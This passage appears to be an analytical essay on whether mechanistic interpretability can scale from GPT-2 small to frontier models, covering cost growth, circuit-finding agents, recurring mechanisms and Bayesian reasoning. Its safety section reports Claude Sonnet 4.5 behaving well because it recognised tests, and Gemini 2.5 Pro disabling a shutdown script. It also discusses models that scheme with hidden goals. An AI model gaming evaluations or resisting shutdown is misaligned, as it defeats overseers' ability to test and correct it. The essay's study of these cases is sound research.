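This kind of selection would matter a great deal if a guess by Google DeepMind's interpretability team is right. Its late 2025 paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, suggests that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team thinks the field's successes come from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. Finding a series of clear mechanisms would then not indicate how hard the rest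 is to explain. The two-name task fits this picture, since researchers described its main heads in 2022 but didn't discover the effect of words like "bone" until 2026.

The remedy is to have a third party choose the task, for example by drawing it at random from a list like the one Michaud and colleagues produced, before anyone has looked at how the model performs it. None of the explanations described so far began this way.

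### How the cost grows

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models, accepts that sparse circuits, today's best method, can't scale to frontier models. The amount of compute that sparse models need supports his view. He expects progress to come in stages. Researchers with an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 would find recurring patterns in it and use them to improve their methods, which would teach them a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. The premise about resources then depends on whether explaining each model reduces the resources needed to explain the next.

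ARC also wants to start small, but its results are discouraging. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers a full understanding of AlgZoo's tiny networks "practically a prerequisite" for the ambitious interpretability of language models. It thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding very complex ones. ARC argues that explaining a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become fairly easy before anyone can explain one with billions, and the 432-parameter network shows that it isn't easy yet.

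ARC's argument is strongest against understanding a whole language model. It is weaker against explaining a single capability, because a large network could have a simpler mechanism for a task than a small one that has to fit everything into 16 neurons. However, nobody has shown that large networks do have simpler mechanisms.

The rate at which the cost grows matters more than the cost of the first explanation. Suppose a full explanation of one capability takes one month of work in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and the target is a model with a trillion, about 8,000 times as many. The month is invented, and so are the growth rates:

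| If the cost grows with | Months of work for the large model |
|---|---|
| the square root of the model's size | 90 |
| the model's size | 8,000 |
| the square of the model's size | 65 million |

No one has measured which row is closest to the truth. The line-breaking study gives some reason for hope, because 11 heads in Haiku's first two layers were enough to estimate the character count well. The in-context-learning circuit in Qwen3-4B is discouraging because it has 189 heads. The two results come from different tasks in different models, so they can't establish a trend.

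The standard for a full explanation may also have to rise as models grow. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of a model's circuits might make GPT-2's output look quite different but not GPT-4's, because the remaining 5% could still be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. The same KL divergence between an explanation and a model would then correspond to far more missing structure in the larger model. A researcher who held this divergence constant across model sizes might think the work required was growing slowly when the explanations were getting worse.

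Besides self-repair, Google DeepMind lists other obstacles to nearly complete reverse-engineering. Larger sparse autoencoders keep revealing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, and the team sees no sign that the error will go away. Modern models also generate long chains of text, hold conversations and call other software, so a single behavior can involve thousands of predictions.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises a different objection, that the description researchers want, both highly detailed and short enough for people to grasp, may not exist for a terabyte-sized model. This objection also applies more to whole models than to single capabilities. An account of line-breaking doesn't have to cover Haiku's knowledge of chemistry, except where that knowledge affects the next word.

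### AI agents that find and label circuits

Explaining a capability now takes a lot of researchers' time, as Gurnee and colleagues say of their own approach, but AI could reduce that time. They first tried to find the mechanism by patching and by training simple classifiers on Haiku's activations, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They suspect that better automatic labels for features, produced with the help of agents, would speed up such work.

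Explaining a circuit involves finding its parts, describing them and checking the descriptions. In 2026, researchers reported progress on all three steps, though checking remains the weakest.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single program to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The program starts from 3,000 promising connections and removes them in batches, with rewards for keeping the circuit small and faithful. Khadka trained it on variants of three tasks, including indirect objects and greater-than, then tested it on seven new tasks. For the six tasks where earlier studies had named parts of the circuit, the program's circuits contained 42 of the 44 named parts. This suggests that some skill at finding circuits carries over from one task to another. But a fresh search for each task still produced smaller circuits with less computation, and the program doesn't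 interpret the circuits it finds.

Other researchers have automated the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that a small commercial language model can cheaply group and label the features in attribution graphs, and that its groups scored as well as human-made groups on automated measures of interpretability. The researchers then labeled graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and searched them for surprising behavior. *ADAG* (2026) describes each group by which words in the prompt influence it and which answers it promotes, instead of only by the words on which its features are active. Neither method removes the error nodes, so the remainder can be as large after labeling as it was before.

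Agents can also design experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanations were known. The agent received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each part of the circuit, it made observations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening in the model. If the test refuted the proposal, it tried another.

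The researchers ran the agent with four language models. The best one put 79% of the parts in the right category out of five, while always guessing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best score for written descriptions was 0.59, where 1 meant that every description was correct. Strong language models usually made reasonable initial guesses. Most failures came later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled on a hypothesis. Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model, uses to add three numbers. The agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 parts with one language model, and with another it explained 6 correctly and 3 partly.

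Agents are harder to judge on ordinary models, where their explanations can only be compared with those of other researchers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on six published circuits, including those for identifying indirect objects and for greater-than comparisons. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but the language model behind the agent seemed to have memorized at least one of the papers and could guess other answers from superficial clues. An agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as a language model that received a fixed set of results.

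The published answers were sometimes wrong too. One head in the small model Pythia-160m was labeled a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Agents are therefore useful for checking existing explanations, and agreement with those explanations is a poor test.

Newer language models have surpassed the ones used in these studies, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Automation makes the second premise more plausible, but how much more depends on the growth rate. If agents cut the work in every step by a factor of 100, the 8,000 months in the table would fall to 80, but the 65 million would only fall to 650,000. To change the growth rate, agents would have to find simpler ways of describing large models, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced dozens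 of features with a few curves. So far, people have had to find such simplifications.

### Whether mechanisms recur

An explanation of GPT-2 small can apply to other models only if they solve the task in a similar way. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that networks tend to converge on similar and fairly concise representations. Its examples include numbers arranged along a helix in language models, and a genetics model whose activations reflect where a species belongs on the tree of life.

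T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly replicated the line-breaking study, looking for the character count in models from several families. It broke 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters, checked how often each model predicted the breaks, and measured how well a simple linear formula could estimate the character count from the model's activations. The last column gives the share of the variation in the count that the formula explained at the best layer.

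| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 |

In the stronger models, the average activations for each count formed a smooth curve, as they had in Haiku. This is good evidence that similar representations arise in models from different developers.

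The replication covers only part of the mechanism. T-Tech didn't intervene in the models, so the results don't show that the models use the count. Every line also had the same maximum width, so the test could not show whether the models compare the count with different widths, as Haiku's boundary heads do. The location of the signal also varied. A linear formula could read the count almost perfectly after one of Haiku's first layers, but in T-Tech's models the best layer was never among the first two.

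Most complete accounts of a capability so far concern the smallest version of GPT-2, which makes GPT-2 the most awkward case. It mostly fails at line-breaking, and not only because of its size. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from the training data. Researchers who had studied only GPT-2 would have found a weak and untidy version of the line-breaking mechanism, if they had found it at all.

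A mechanism may also recur only in part. Induction heads appear in many models, yet even the near-identical models that He and colleagues compared differed in how many heads they needed for the two-name task. If only the general idea recurs, researchers can use an explanation of a small model to decide what to look for in a large one, which would have saved Gurnee and colleagues their false start. Researchers would still have to work out the details and the remainder separately for each model.

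### What safety questions ask

Leo Gao gives two reasons why understanding mechanisms would help with safety. First, behavior alone may not distinguish a trustworthy model from a scheming one, which pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. He compares testing behavior to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and understanding mechanisms to using a debugger that reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Second, future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

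An explanation of a capability covers a fixed set of prompts, with a rule for the right answer to each. Some questions about safety have this form. For example, researchers could write some prompts that look like tests and some that don't, and ask how a model tells them apart. But no fixed set of prompts covers the question "does this model have hidden goals?", because the answer depends on what the model would do in situations nobody has thought of. To give a reassuring answer, researchers would have to rule out hidden goals in those situations too.

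The objection that full understanding is unattainable, made by a commenter on Leo Gao's essay, is strongest here. Explaining one capability, however well, leaves the rest of the model unexamined, and hidden structure there could invalidate the answer. The commenter objects to promising something that is probably impossible, but likes most of the ambitious research programs and wants them to continue, partly because they seem more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems.

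Google DeepMind goes further and argues that safety work doesn't need anything close to a full explanation. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a vector representing this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than the vector.

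In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. Without looking inside the model, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team therefore recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first. This advice came partly from disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing how much a somewhat lower error mattered. When they tried a practical task, classifiers built from the autoencoders' features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data. Nanda (2025) made the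 same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team doesn't recommend working on GPT-2 small, because such models are so far from the frontier that researchers may study quirks that don't generalize. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. But it would judge that work by its results on practical tasks, and by that standard a full explanation of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" would have little value unless it led to progress on such tasks.

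Critics object to judging interpretability by its practical impact. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that a focus on impact steers people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that using only practical measures favors methods that beat simple baselines, whether or not they produce any understanding.

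The Sonnet example also shows that the pragmatic approach can leave the cause of a behavior uncertain. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened. An explanation of what the vector does inside the model could settle the question without covering the whole model.

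The two sides disagree more about where the next researcher should work than about facts. The older dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* recommends practical projects and work that tests the core ambitious hopes over extending mediocre results to bigger models. A full explanation of one capability would test those hopes. It would give the least support to the fourth of the four premises, because learning how a model picks a name cannot show that safety questions have the same form.

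### Why failure would be stronger evidence than success

If researchers could fully explain an important capability of a frontier model, they could almost certainly explain a simple one in GPT-2 small. But success with GPT-2 small would be far from enough to show that they could do the same for a frontier model. Failure would therefore be stronger evidence against being able to explain frontier models than success would be for it.

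Bayes' rule shows by how much:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true / chance of the result if it is false)

The hypothesis is that within ten years, researchers will fully explain a safety-relevant capability of a frontier model. Suppose someone gives this a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and no one has estimated them.

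Suppose also that researchers make a serious attempt to explain one capability of GPT-2 small, and that they have a 90% chance of success if the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Success multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and raises its probability from 10% to 20%. Failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.6, or one-sixth, and lowers the probability to about 2%.

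A failure is this informative only if the attempt was serious. If a small team gave up after a few months, the chance of failure might be 50% even if the hypothesis were true and 70% if it were false, so the failure would lower the hypothesis's probability only to about 7%. Most attempts so far have been closer to this kind, with a few researchers working on each circuit and usually not aiming for a full explanation. The parts they left unexplained are therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the failure of a serious attempt would be.

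Successes also differ in strength. In this table, each result after the first adds a condition to the one before it:

| Full explanation of | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy task in a model trained to be simple | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| A task the researchers chose, in an ordinary dense model | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| A task someone else chose, in an ordinary dense model | 80% | 20% | 31% |
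| Such tasks in dense models of several sizes, at falling cost | 60% | 5% | 57% |

The first result would barely matter, because people would expect it either way. Using an ordinary dense model removes the worry that training made the problem easy, and having someone else choose the task addresses the first premise.

The odds would change most if the work needed for a full explanation fell across several model sizes. This trend would bear directly on the second premise, for which there is hardly any evidence, and if the same descriptions kept working from one model to the next, it would support the third as well. It would also follow from Leo Gao's argument that each interpretable model should make the next one easier to interpret. If the hypothesis were false because large models are too complicated, such a trend would be very surprising.

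To measure the trend properly, researchers would have to explain the same capability in models of, say, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, to the same standard and with the same tools. If they used better AI agents for each larger model, the effort required might fall only because the agents had improved.
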